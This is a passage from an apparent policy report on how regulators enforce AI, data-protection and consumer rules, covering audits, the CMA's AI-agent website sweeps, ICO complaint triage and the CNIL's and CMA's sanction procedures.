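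Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on a truthful report. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

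The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. For example, random assignment without re-checks might leave auditors free to do no work.

A city could apply the same system to hiring software. Suppose 1,000 employers each pay $10,000 into a fund. The city assigns auditors at random from an approved list and pays them $9,000 per audit. The remaining $1 million pays other auditors $10,000 each to repeat 100 of the audits, chosen at random. An auditor whose ratios fail the re-check gets no work the following year. Employers pay no more than if they had hired auditors directly for $10,000 each, and the city needs only enough staff to run the fund.

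Re-checking would work better for impact ratios than for most of what AI auditors examine. Two competent people working from the same hiring records should arrive at the same ratio, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a company's risk management is adequate. Whoever does the re-check would also need the hiring records, but Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only a summary.

### Audits for privacy, security and online platforms

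Audit duties outside AI also tend to let the company choose and pay its auditor. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settles a privacy case, its order often requires an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval. These assessments test whether a company's privacy controls work as the company itself describes them. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were operating effectively in the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

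The FTC's next order against Facebook, in 2019, required the assessor to gather evidence independently and not rely primarily on what managers say. It also gave the FTC the power to remove the assessor, though the company still pays for the assessments.

California's rules on cybersecurity audits, in force since January 2026, also bar auditors from relying mainly on managers' statements. But the auditor can be an employee, as long as they report to an executive who does not run the security programme. The largest businesses must finish their first audit by 1 April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. Each business sends CalPrivacy a signed certificate that it completed the audit, but keeps the report. The agency can easily check for missing certificates, but it must ask for the reports to learn anything about a company's security. Data brokers must have a separate outside audit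 every three years from 2028.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, covering nearly all their duties under the Act. The audit firm can't have sold related services to the platform in the year before the audit and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or justify making no changes. The European Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without confidential information.

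Platform auditors have a harder job than New York's auditors because many of the platforms' duties are open-ended. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children, and auditors have to decide which measures meet that standard. Each platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, which gives it some influence over the auditor's decision.

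| | Picks the auditor | Pays | Criteria | Sees the report | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Law 144** | Employer | Employer | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The public, in summary | The city, from the summary |
| **Gujarat, normal system** | Plant | Plant | Pollution limits | Regulator | Nobody, as a rule |
| **Gujarat, experiment** | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution limits | Regulator | Engineers, on a random sample |
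| **Facebook's 2012 order** | Company, with FTC approval | Company | The company's own privacy controls | FTC | FTC, if it investigates |
| **California cybersecurity** | Company, which may use its own staff | Company | Security controls listed in the rules | Company, and the agency on request | The agency, if it asks |
| **Digital Services Act** | Platform | Platform | Most of the Act's duties | Commission in full, the public in part | Commission, if it investigates |

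Only the Gujarat experiment took both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the firm, and it was the only system that routinely re-checked results. A legislature that can't set up a central fund could still add random re-checks to any of the other systems. This is probably the cheapest improvement, because auditors don't know which reports someone will test, so checking some can deter false reporting in all of them.

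### Software that goes shopping

An authority that tests products itself doesn't depend on auditors. Consumer regulators have long run "sweeps", in which officials check many websites for the same few problems over a short period. In a sweep announced in 2023, authorities from 25 European countries examined 399 online shops and found manipulative designs, such as fake countdown timers, on 148 of them. Checking by hand limits how many sites a sweep can cover and how often officials can repeat it.

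The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has started to use AI agents, which are programs that can operate websites on their own. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court, and one of its first targets was "drip pricing", in which a shop advertises one price and adds compulsory charges later. An official can detect this by going through a purchase and comparing the advertised price with the final total. An agent can do the same on many websites and record every screen.

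The CMA reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, according to Paul, Weiss' *Consumer protection in the spotlight*. It looked for drip pricing, misleading countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes for extra services. In November 2025 it wrote to 100 firms about their practices and opened eight investigations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One concerned StubHub, a ticket marketplace that had shown some buyers its delivery and service fees only at the last stage of checkout. The AI agents led to that case and at least two others, all of which ended in fines, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026).

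A quarter of the firms received a letter and 2% faced an investigation, which is roughly the shape of the enforcement pyramid. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement one year on* (2026) reports that a separate sweep of businesses that publish reviews led to another 54 advisory letters. By April 2026 the CMA had investigated 14 businesses, sent 157 letters and issued 46 formal demands for information, according to *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* by the law firm Gordons.

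Sweeping more sites also produces more mistakes. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 shops, 500 of which break the rule. If it catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 3% of the law-abiding shops, it flags 450 shops correctly and 285 wrongly, so nearly two in five flagged shops have done nothing wrong. An official therefore needs to look at the saved screens before the authority accuses anyone. At ten minutes per flagged shop, this would take about 120 hours, far less than checking all 10,000 by hand. A letter asking a firm to check its pricing also does less damage than a fine if the firm has done nothing wrong.

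Firms can also try to fool a regulator's software agent. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and a website could show a compliant checkout page to any visitor it identified as the regulator's agent. Even an honest shop may show different prices to different customers. A regulator should therefore vary the location, device and browsing history that its agents present, and occasionally compare the results with what ordinary customers saw.

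### Which AI duties a sweep can test

A sweep can test compliance with a duty if a member of the public using the product could see a breach. Several AI duties meet this condition, at least in part.

| Duty | What the authority's software could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to a chatbot | Open the chat and look for the notice | Chats that only existing customers can reach |
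| Mark AI-generated images | Generate images and look for the mark | Marks that users remove afterwards |
| Publish a yearly bias audit | Find the summary and check its date | Whether an employer with no summary is covered |
| Register a high-risk system | Compare products on sale with the register | Systems that a firm builds for its own use |
| Explain a refusal | Very little without applying for something | Most refusals |
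| Keep adequate records | Nothing | Everything |

The search for bias audits in New York was effectively a manual sweep. At four employers per student and half an hour per employer, it took at most about 310 hours. Software could repeat the search every month, but employers would still decide whether the law applies to them. Application forms often reveal which company's recruitment software an employer uses, so a sweep could at least produce a list of employers to question.

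Researchers can also test for some hiring bias from outside a firm by sending fictitious applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and varied the applicants' names at random. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back, and a fifth of the companies accounted for roughly half of that gap. An authority could use results like these to choose which employers to inspect.

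If one employer's software shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women, an authority testing it this way would need about 1,250 fake applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard, and most employers would notice that many. Direct access to the software makes testing much easier, because an official can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores.

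But a test that changes only the name on a CV can miss the bias that the impact ratio measures. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in their career. It gives John and Jane the same score if their CVs are otherwise identical, so the test finds no bias. If more women than men take time off to look after children, the tool still shortlists a smaller share of women than of men. Only the employer's records of real applicants would show this.

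Testing also needs legal authority. Fake accounts and applications may break a website's terms of use, and asking an image generator for sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even if the tester is checking that it blocks such requests. EU product safety law lets market surveillance authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. Legislators elsewhere would have to grant similar powers before their authorities could run many of these tests.

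An authority has to look inside the firm to check duties that can't be tested from outside. Under the AI Act, it can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Britain's ICO has shown that such inspections can also work by consent. In 2023 and 2024 it audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted fully or in part. It found that some tools guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, without the applicants knowing.

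## Taking in complaints and finding the pattern in them

Inspections and sweeps cover only the firms and problems an authority chooses to look at. Complaints come from anybody with a problem, sometimes about firms the authority has never heard of. Collecting them costs almost nothing, but reading and answering them takes far more staff time, and in several countries the number of complaints has recently grown much faster than the staff.

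Britain's ICO received 42,315 data protection complaints in 2024/25 and 76,743 in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*.

### How the queue grew

Until 2026 the ICO handled most complaints in the order they arrived. It had no team for sorting them and no consistent criteria for recognising urgent ones (ICO, *Data protection complaint handling approach*, 2025). A complaint about a practice that harmed thousands of people could therefore wait behind hundreds of minor ones. Most complaints concerned the right of access, which lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them.

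In 2023/24 the ICO answered 85% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%. The next year complaints rose by only 6.5%, but it answered 30% in time, partly because it could not fill vacancies. The fall was so steep because unanswered cases accumulate. Open cases rose from 9,168 to 15,810, so the office must have closed roughly 35,700 cases while 42,300 arrived. By August 2025 the average wait for an outcome was about 26 weeks. People who were waiting asked the ICO to speed up their cases or complained about the delay, which took up more staff time.

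Of the cases the ICO completed in 2024/25, 67% ended in advice with no further action, and 33% led to informal action. The 67% includes complaints in which the ICO saw no breach and others that came to it too early, so it is hard to tell how many valid complaints led to no further action.

In 2025/26 the ICO answered 27.4% of complaints within 90 days, and the share it answered within six months fell from 98.4% to 69.5%, according to *The ICO at a turning point* by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues. It issued eight fines and two enforcement notices under the UK's version of the GDPR that year. Several of the fines, including £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita, followed cyber-attacks, which firms generally have to report themselves. Complaints therefore lead directly to formal penalties even less often than these totals suggest.

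### What a complainant does now

Suppose a British lender refuses a customer credit and ignores her request for an explanation. Since 19 June 2026 the law has given her a right to complain directly to the lender. The lender must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days, then investigate and respond "without undue delay", as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The law sets no fixed deadline for the response, so a lender could acknowledge the complaint on day 30 and take months to answer it.

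If the lender's response doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the ICO, which asks for a copy of her complaint to the lender. An official then decides how far to look into it, using criteria published in the ICO's *Data protection framework*. The official is more likely to look closely if the problem has caused serious harm, affects many people or people who need extra support, or falls within the ICO's strategic priorities, or if people have no real choice about giving the organisation their data. The official is less likely to do so if the organisation seems to have complied or is already fixing the problem.

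If the complaint passes, it goes to a case officer, who can question both sides. The ICO's *Make a complaint about how an organisation has used your personal information* says this currently takes up to 40 weeks from submission. If it does not, the ICO may record it "for information purposes" without contacting the lender. She can ask for a review by another officer, who responds within 30 days.

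Her complaint would have a better chance if the lender were ignoring thousands of similar requests, but she has no way to find that out. The ICO might know, if enough other customers have complained.

### Does triage abandon the complainant?

The Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, two campaign groups, threatened the ICO with legal action over the new system in June 2026. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) argues that the ICO shelves complaints about low or moderate harm without challenging the company responsible. People must then put up with the breach or pay for a court case. According to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, the groups' lawyers also argue that sorting a complaint is materially different from investigating it, and that the law requires an investigation.

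The Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach to data protection* makes the legal argument in more detail. The ICO relies on *Delo*, a 2023 case in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that it has broad discretion over how far to investigate. On the group's narrower reading, the ICO can close a complaint that contains no evidence of a breach, but still has to express a view on whether a breach is likely. The group also objects to the ICO using its own strategic priorities as a criterion, because the main purpose of a complaint is to put right what happened to the person who made it.

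The ICO told the groups in reply that its screening legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. Its practical defence is stronger. The ICO's funding does not rise with the number of complaints, as it points out in the *Executive summary* of its consultation results. If a case officer spent one working day on each of last year's complaints, the office would need about 350 officers, a third of its staff.

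The critics also point out how few sanctions the ICO imposes. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* counts one case of "regulatory action" among 25,582 complaints in 2024, while the ICO's own figures show informal action in a third of completed cases. Both figures can be right, because the first seems to count only formal measures. But a regulator that almost never goes beyond informal action gives firms little reason to fear escalation. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, criticised the ICO for issuing no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year.

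The critics are right that when the ICO only logs a complaint, the person who made it gets no answer, and the firm may not know she complained. But sending every complaint to a case officer would bring back the queue, in which people with serious problems waited as long as everyone else. A cheaper improvement would be for the ICO's software to forward each logged complaint to the firm and set a date for its reply. Failing to reply by then would be a breach that the software could record.

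### Twelve complaints in a month

The ICO also looks for patterns in the complaints it logs. Under a rule it published on 28 July 2026, it reviews any organisation that attracts twelve complaints within one month, according to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026). Staff look for repeated problems in the complaints and compare them with other information the office holds. They may then contact the organisation, monitor it, refer it for enforcement or do nothing. They check again every six months for at least two years but do not reopen closed complaints.

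At the 2025/26 rate of about 6,400 complaints a month, at most about 530 organisations could reach twelve in any month, so the ICO could probably manage the reviews.

In the consultation, 54% of respondents supported the approach and 32% opposed it, according to the ICO's *The proposed ‘threshold approach’*. Some worried that firms would stay just below the threshold, or that people would organise complaints to push a firm over it. The first worry is probably smaller than it looks, because monthly complaint numbers vary by chance. If complaints arrive independently at an average of eight a month, a firm has about a 75% probability of receiving twelve or more in at least one month of a year. At an average of four, the probability is about 1%.

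A bigger problem is that the ICO applies the same threshold to every organisation, so a large bank may reach it every month through ordinary mistakes, while a small lender that ignores every request may never reach it. The ICO says that the threshold only indicates a possible problem and that it is looking for ways not to overlook small organisations. One way would be to compare a firm's complaints with its number of customers.

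For AI, it matters even more whether complaints are counted by product or by employer. Suppose 200 employers use the same recruitment software, and each attracts one complaint a year because the software produces meaningless explanations. No employer comes near twelve complaints a month, but the software accounts for almost 17. An authority can see this only if the complaint form records the product as well as the employer. Applicants rarely know the product's name, so the law would have to make employers include the name or register number in the rejection letter.

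### Complaints written with chatbots

Other European authorities have also had sharp increases, though they count differently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, but this total includes queries, and only 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process (Matheson, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). It concluded 11,734 cases (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*). France's authority, the CNIL, received a record 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 investigations (CNIL, *Annual report*, 2026). The German state of Hesse also had a steep rise (heise online, *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*), as did the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

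| Authority | Received in 2025 | Increase on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (financial year 2025/26) | 76,743 complaints | 81% |
| France | 20,150 complaints | 10% |
| Ireland | 16,160 complaints and queries | 45% |
| Hesse | 6,070 complaints | 58% |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 2,725 complaints | 391% |

Many authorities attribute the increase partly to chatbots. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) links many of the new Irish cases to AI. People have pasted their prompts into the complaint form along with the chatbot's replies, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*. Austria's authority recognises such complaints by their length and references to particular GDPR provisions, according to the law firm E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*. The European Data Protection Supervisor found most of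 the complaints it received inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.

This evidence comes from officials' impressions, and a careful person could also write a long letter that cites the law without a chatbot. The French figure is also hard to square with this explanation, because people in France have the same chatbots. But a fall in the effort of complaining fits the British data better than the main alternative, that more people know their rights. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) puts public awareness of data rights at 16% in both 2024/25 and 2025/26, while complaints nearly doubled.

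Easier complaining helps people who could not have written a legal letter themselves, but it also leaves officials with long documents to read that may be inaccurate. An authority can reduce this reading by replacing the free-text letter with a form that asks for the firm's name, the date of the request and the date of any reply. For an unanswered access request, these facts and a copy of the request are nearly all the evidence the authority needs. A person would still have to review disputes over whether the firm sent everything.

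### What EU law requires of the authority

EU authorities have less freedom than the ICO to record a complaint and do nothing more about it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), two people complained that a German credit agency had kept records of their discharged debts for too long, and Hesse's data protection authority rejected the complaints. The Court of Justice held that a complaint is not like a petition, which an authority only has to read and answer. National courts can fully review the authority's decision, including its substance.

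An authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a penalty. In *Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank employee had looked at a customer's data without permission, and the bank had disciplined her. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The Court held that an authority can, in exceptional cases, decline to use its corrective powers if the firm has already ended the breach and made sure that it won't happen again. Otherwise it normally has to act. Logging a well-supported complaint without contacting the firm would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

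The Court has also held, in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), that an authority can't refuse a person's complaints as "excessive" merely because there are many of them. It has to show an abusive intention. In that case, Austria's authority had stopped dealing with a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. An authority therefore can't turn someone away just because they use a chatbot to file complaints often.

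When an authority falls behind, these rights create more work for the courts. In Austria, court actions against the authority for failing to act rose from 56 in 2024 to 108 in 2025, according to E+H.

Cross-border cases have been the slowest, and an EU regulation on GDPR procedure, adopted in November 2025, sets deadlines for them from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. Ireland's TikTok inquiry, which took about 43 months, would have exceeded even the extended limit of 27 months. A simplified procedure has a limit of 12 months. The regulation also sets common rules on what a complaint must contain, and lets the authority close a complaint early if the firm has fixed the breach of the person's rights and the complainant doesn't object in time.

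### Complaints by organisations

The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may also let such organisations complain without a client. The most active is noyb, a Vienna group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. Its 2021 campaign on cookie banners resembled a private enforcement pyramid. The group wrote software that detected unlawful banners, such as ones with no button to refuse tracking, and sent the companies more than 500 draft complaints, with instructions for fixing the problem and a month to comply. According to noyb, the companies corrected 42% of the violations in that time, and it then filed 422 formal complaints with ten authorities.

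These complaints give an authority a pattern that somebody else has already found, with the same kind of evidence for every firm. But campaign groups choose their subjects. If staff have to choose between 422 complaints about cookie banners and one about an unfair credit model, they may work on the banners because the evidence is easier to read.

Organisations matter most when the people affected don't know what has happened. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face search engine for police, and hardly any of the people in them knew. In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and other groups filed complaints in five countries, using the right of access to show that the company held particular people's faces. The Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The company had no office in the EU and disputed that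 European law applied to it, so the authorities still faced the problem of collecting the fines.

### Publishing the complaints

In the US, a complaint can have an effect even if no official investigates it. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond and up to 60 in harder cases. Since 2012 it has also published complaints in an online database that shows the company, the product, the kind of problem and whether the company replied on time. From 2015 consumers could also choose to publish their own account of the problem, with identifying details removed.

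*Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) found that after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing mortgage complaints, applications fell more at banks with more complaints, particularly where borrowers were more sophisticated and lenders competed harder. This supports the idea that publication puts pressure on firms, but the effect depends on customers being able to read the data and go elsewhere, and job applicants seldom have that choice.

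Researchers can also use the database to find patterns that no single complaint shows. Begley and Purnanandam (2021), in *Color and Credit*, found more complaints about banks' service in areas with lower incomes and less education, and still more in areas with larger minority populations. But complaint counts also depend on how likely people are to complain. Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared complaints with actual victims in consumer protection cases and found that people in heavily minority areas complained less relative to the number of victims. If that holds for banking too, the database understates the problems in those areas.

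Publishing complaints carries risks. The CFPB does not verify the facts of each complaint, and complaints are easy to produce in bulk. It received about 3.2 million in 2024, most of them about credit reports, and some came from businesses that charge people to dispute their credit records. The ICO publishes how many complaints it receives about each organisation but has decided not to name those that reach its threshold, because reaching it does not prove a breach.

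### Breaches that nobody can see

People report problems they notice. According to the ICO's *Objective 1*, one sender in Britain sent almost a million unlawful marketing texts, and recipients made more than 19,000 reports, about one for every 50 texts, by forwarding the texts to a free number. The ICO took action against the sender.

People can also notice a harm without seeing what caused it. During the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, thousands of parents knew that the tax authority had wrongly ordered them to repay money, and many protested for years. But they could not complain about the risk-scoring model that had helped select people for checks, because they did not know about it. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

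Rejected job applicants are in a similar position, so the two complaints New York City received in two years are weak evidence of whether employers there obeyed the law. Suppose an employer unlawfully rejects 10,000 applicants without explaining the software's part in the decision. If 2% find out that software ranked them, 16% of those know their data rights, and one in 20 of those complains, the authority receives one or two complaints. If the employer has to tell everyone about the software, the authority receives 80. If the notice also states the applicant's rights and links to the complaint form, the authority could receive 500. The 2% and the one in 20 are guesses, but the calculation shows why a duty to give notice can do more for enforcement than a simpler complaint form.

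From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that a system makes or helps make decisions about them. If such a decision significantly harms someone, they will generally also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role. But if a deployer gives no notice, the people affected may have no reason to suspect a breach.

The AI Act gives a broad right to complain but few rights after that. An organisation can complain in its own name without first finding a victim, so a group like noyb could test a hiring tool, find that it ranks women lower and file the results. In Bavaria, 21% of the 9,746 submissions to the data watchdog in 2025 came from people with no personal stake, according to PPC Land's *Bavaria’s data watchdog hit a record 9,746 complaints in 2025*. EU product safety law requires market surveillance authorities to have a procedure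 for following up complaints, but the AI Act sets no deadline, gives the complainant no right to hear the outcome and creates no right to sue an authority that does nothing.

Under the AI Act, only companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it to the AI Office, and their complaints must identify the facts and the provisions concerned. A company that depends on the model's developer may hesitate to complain. The developer's employees often know more, and EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the Act since August 2026.

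### When complaints work

Complaints are a good way to enforce a duty if the person affected can notice what happened, recognise it as a breach and report it easily. The authority also needs to be able to confirm the breach without much work and connect the complaint with similar ones about the same firm or product. Finally, complaining has to get the person an answer, a correction or, where the law provides it, a binding decision on their individual claim.

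An unanswered request for an explanation meets all these conditions if the form records the dates. A chatbot that pretends to be human meets most of them, although some users will never realise they were deceived. Biased ranking and poor testing do not meet the first one.

For these hidden breaches, an authority should not treat a low number of complaints as a reason to leave a firm alone. It can check whether complaints are a useful guide by auditing a few systems chosen at random from those on the register with no complaints, and comparing them with systems that have drawn complaints. If both groups break the rules equally often, the number of complaints depends mainly on whether people know how to complain.

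## Penalising a breach by notice, fixed penalty or settlement

An authority can penalise a proven breach through very different procedures. In September 2025 France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €325 million, partly over adverts in Gmail that looked like emails, three years after the privacy group noyb complained. CNIL also imposed 67 sanctions that year through a simplified procedure, in which one person decides and the fine cannot exceed €20,000 (*Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026). Most breaches of AI duties, such as an unexplained credit refusal, will need something closer to the simplified procedure.

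### From a letter to a full fine

The table lists the main instruments roughly in order of severity, though bad publicity can cost a well-known brand more than a fine.

| Instrument | What the firm faces | What it costs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Notice that the authority suspects a breach | Very little, plus a later check on whether the firm changed |
| Compliance order | A deadline for correcting the breach | Enough investigation to establish the breach, and a check after the deadline |
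| Cure period | No penalty if it corrects the breach in time | The same, but the authority gives up the fine |
| Fixed penalty | A set or capped sum | A short written procedure |
| Daily penalty | A sum that grows until the breach ends | Proof of two dates |
| Negotiated settlement | A reduced fine, in return for admitting the breach | Some months of investigation, but rarely an appeal |
| Publicity | Customers, staff and competitors hear about the breach | A press release, and a legal risk if the facts are wrong |
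| Full fine | Up to a share of worldwide turnover | Often years of investigation, then probably a court case |

Regulators can send warning letters cheaply and in bulk. According to *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime*, a review by the law firm Ashurst, 90% of the 54 firms that received letters after the CMA's sweep of online reviews made changes. Similarly, the CNIL reports that about 90% of the websites it ordered to fix their HTTPS encryption now comply. Neither authority had a comparison group, and both were dealing with faults that an official can see on a website. Firms might respond less readily to a letter about something hidden, such as poor testing.

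A letter also strengthens a later case. In *B2C businesses*, the law firm Travers Smith warns that a company that ignores a letter may face a higher fine, and notes that the CMA's most recent drip pricing investigations concern companies that had already received letters.

Full fines suit cases where the harm is large or the law is new. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, working with the CNIL, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers.

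### France's simplified procedure

France introduced the simplified procedure in 2022, after several years of rising complaints. Netter, a legal scholar, says its purpose is to handle low-stakes cases in bulk with fewer staff. CNIL's flowchart *Les procédures de sanction* sets out the steps.

1. A complaint or an inspection produces a file. The CNIL's president can close it, remind the organisation of its obligations, order it to comply or start a sanction procedure.
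2. If the case is simple and not very serious, the president can choose the simplified route. A member of the CNIL's staff, the rapporteur, writes a report proposing a penalty.
3. The organisation has one month to reply in writing.
4. The chair of the "restricted committee", which decides the CNIL's sanctions, rules alone or hands the case to another member. There is no hearing unless the organisation asks for one.
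5. The decision can be a reprimand, a fine of up to €20,000, or an order to comply with a penalty of up to €100 for each day of delay. The CNIL does not name the organisation.

The chair of the restricted committee cannot be the CNIL's president, so the person who starts a case never decides it. The chair can also refuse the simplified procedure and send the case back to the ordinary one, according to Hogan Lovells' *Reform of the procedure before the French Data Protection Authority*. In the ordinary procedure, one of the CNIL's commissioners acts as rapporteur and the full committee of six holds a hearing. The committee can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum and publish its decision.

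The CNIL issued 21 sanctions in 2022 and 87 in 2024, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2025). It imposed 69 of the 87 under its simplified procedure, with fines and penalty payments totalling €715,500, or about €10,500 each.

The following year's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) counts 83 sanctions, 67 of them simplified. The most common grounds were poor security (14 organisations), not answering the CNIL (14 organisations), and ignoring requests from people who wanted to see or erase their data or object to its use (14 decisions). The lack of a reply is enough to prove either of the last two breaches. The security cases involved faults such as weak passwords and shared accounts, which an inspector can spot without an expert inquiry.

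The CNIL also uses the simplified procedure to enforce its compliance orders. In 2024 it ordered dozens of organisations to answer people's requests, then started simplified proceedings against several that still did nothing. The number of organisations sanctioned for ignoring the CNIL itself fell from 27 in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Organisations may have learned to reply, or the CNIL may have chosen other cases.

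Small fines also attract few appeals. Of the 11 court challenges to sanctions that the CNIL received in 2025, ten concerned the ordinary procedure and only one the simplified procedure. But 67 sanctions in a year with 20,150 complaints is about one for every 300, so a firm that breaks the rules is still unlikely to face even a small fine.

### The CMA's first year

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA fine firms without going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, and the CMA can also order refunds. White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* contrasts the CMA's first such decision, which took less than five months, with competition investigations, which routinely take years.

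The CMA opened that case in November 2025 against the AA, a motoring company that owns two driving schools. Between April and December, learners booking lessons online saw prices that left out a compulsory £3 booking fee. In April 2026 the CMA fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered it to refund more than 80,000 customers, who did not have to apply. The average refund was about £9, a sum few of them would have sued over.

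Osborne Clarke reports two more decisions by July. In the table, the pre-discount fines for StubHub and Marks Electrical are calculated from the fines they paid.

| Firm | Breach | Fine before discount | Fine | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Added a booking fee late | £7 million | £4.2 million | Over £760,000 in total |
| StubHub | Added ticket fees at the last stage | £1.48 million | £889,200 | About £10 each for more than 50,000 customers |
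| Marks Electrical | Added extra services by default | £1.2 million | £720,000 | Yes |
| Euro Car Parks | Did not answer an information request | No settlement | £473,000 | None |

The CMA issued its first fine under the new powers to Euro Car Parks in December 2025, although it had not accused the company of breaking consumer law. The CMA sent the company a formal demand for information in July and tried seven times to get a response, including by hand delivery. Staff thought the letters were a scam and blocked the CMA's email addresses. The company answered only in October, when the CMA told it that a fine was likely.

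The CMA rejected the company's excuses because the emails came from official government addresses and nobody had telephoned to check. It set the fine at 75% of the maximum, which was 1% of annual turnover. Euro Car Parks has appealed. This may be the most useful of the four cases for an authority that supervises AI, because such an authority cannot enforce most duties that depend on firms' records unless it can make firms hand them over.

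### By day, by person or by turnover

A legislature can tie the size of a penalty to the length of the breach, the number of people affected or the firm's turnover. Suppose two lenders spend 90 days ignoring their customers' requests for an explanation. The rates in the table are invented.

| | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €5 million | €5 billion |
| Customers ignored | 20 | 2,000 |
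| Penalty at €200 a day | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Penalty at €500 per customer | €10,000 | €1 million |
| Penalty at 0.5% of turnover | €25,000 | €25 million |

A daily penalty is the easiest to calculate, as California's fines on data brokers show, but the large lender would hardly notice €18,000. A penalty per person follows the harm more closely, but the authority needs a reliable count of the people affected, and the firm usually holds the records. Software also lets a small firm affect many people, so an employer with 50 staff that wrongly rejects 10,000 online applicants without explanation would owe €5 million at the same rate.

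A fine based on turnover reflects what a firm can afford, but it can be far out of proportion to the breach. In the AA case, the CMA started from 15% of the whole group's UK turnover and took off 5% for cooperation, which gave £206 million. It then cut the fine to £7 million as disproportionate, because the driving lessons were a small part of the business and the breach had lasted less than a year. When the last step removes 97% of the figure, the size of the fine depends much more on the CMA's judgement than on the formula, and other firms can't easily predict theirs.

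For routine breaches, a daily penalty that rises with the size of the firm is probably the best compromise. To calculate it, officials would need only two dates and the firm's last published accounts.

### What a settlement discount buys

A firm that settles before the CMA issues provisional findings can get up to 40% off the fine. In return, the firm admits the breach, accepts a shorter procedure and usually gives up its right to appeal.

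Suppose a firm faces a £7 million fine, or £4.2 million if it settles, and expects to spend £1 million on lawyers if it fights. If it thinks it would lose with probability *q*, fighting costs £7 million × *q* plus £1 million on average, so settling is cheaper when *q* is above about 46%. The firm therefore has reason to settle if its case is weak but still has reason to fight if it has a good argument.

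The CMA benefits from settling mainly by saving staff time. Travers Smith points out that the CMA opened three new inquiries into drip pricing within two months of announcing the settlements in its first cases on the practice. The settlement discount costs the CMA nothing directly, because its fines go to the Treasury, as the CNIL's go to the French state. But an authority that doesn't keep its fines may be too willing to discount them.

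The discount also weakens deterrence. I treat the £760,000 in fees as the AA's gain, although this probably overstates it, since the company could have included the £3 in its advertised price. With the full fine and the refunds, a firm would lose £7.76 million if caught, so it could expect to profit from breaking the law only if the chance of being caught was below about 10%. The discount raises this threshold to about 15%. The CMA investigated only 2% of the businesses in its pricing sweep. On these figures, neither fine would deter a firm that cared only about money, and the advisory letters probably did more to change behaviour.

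### Publicity

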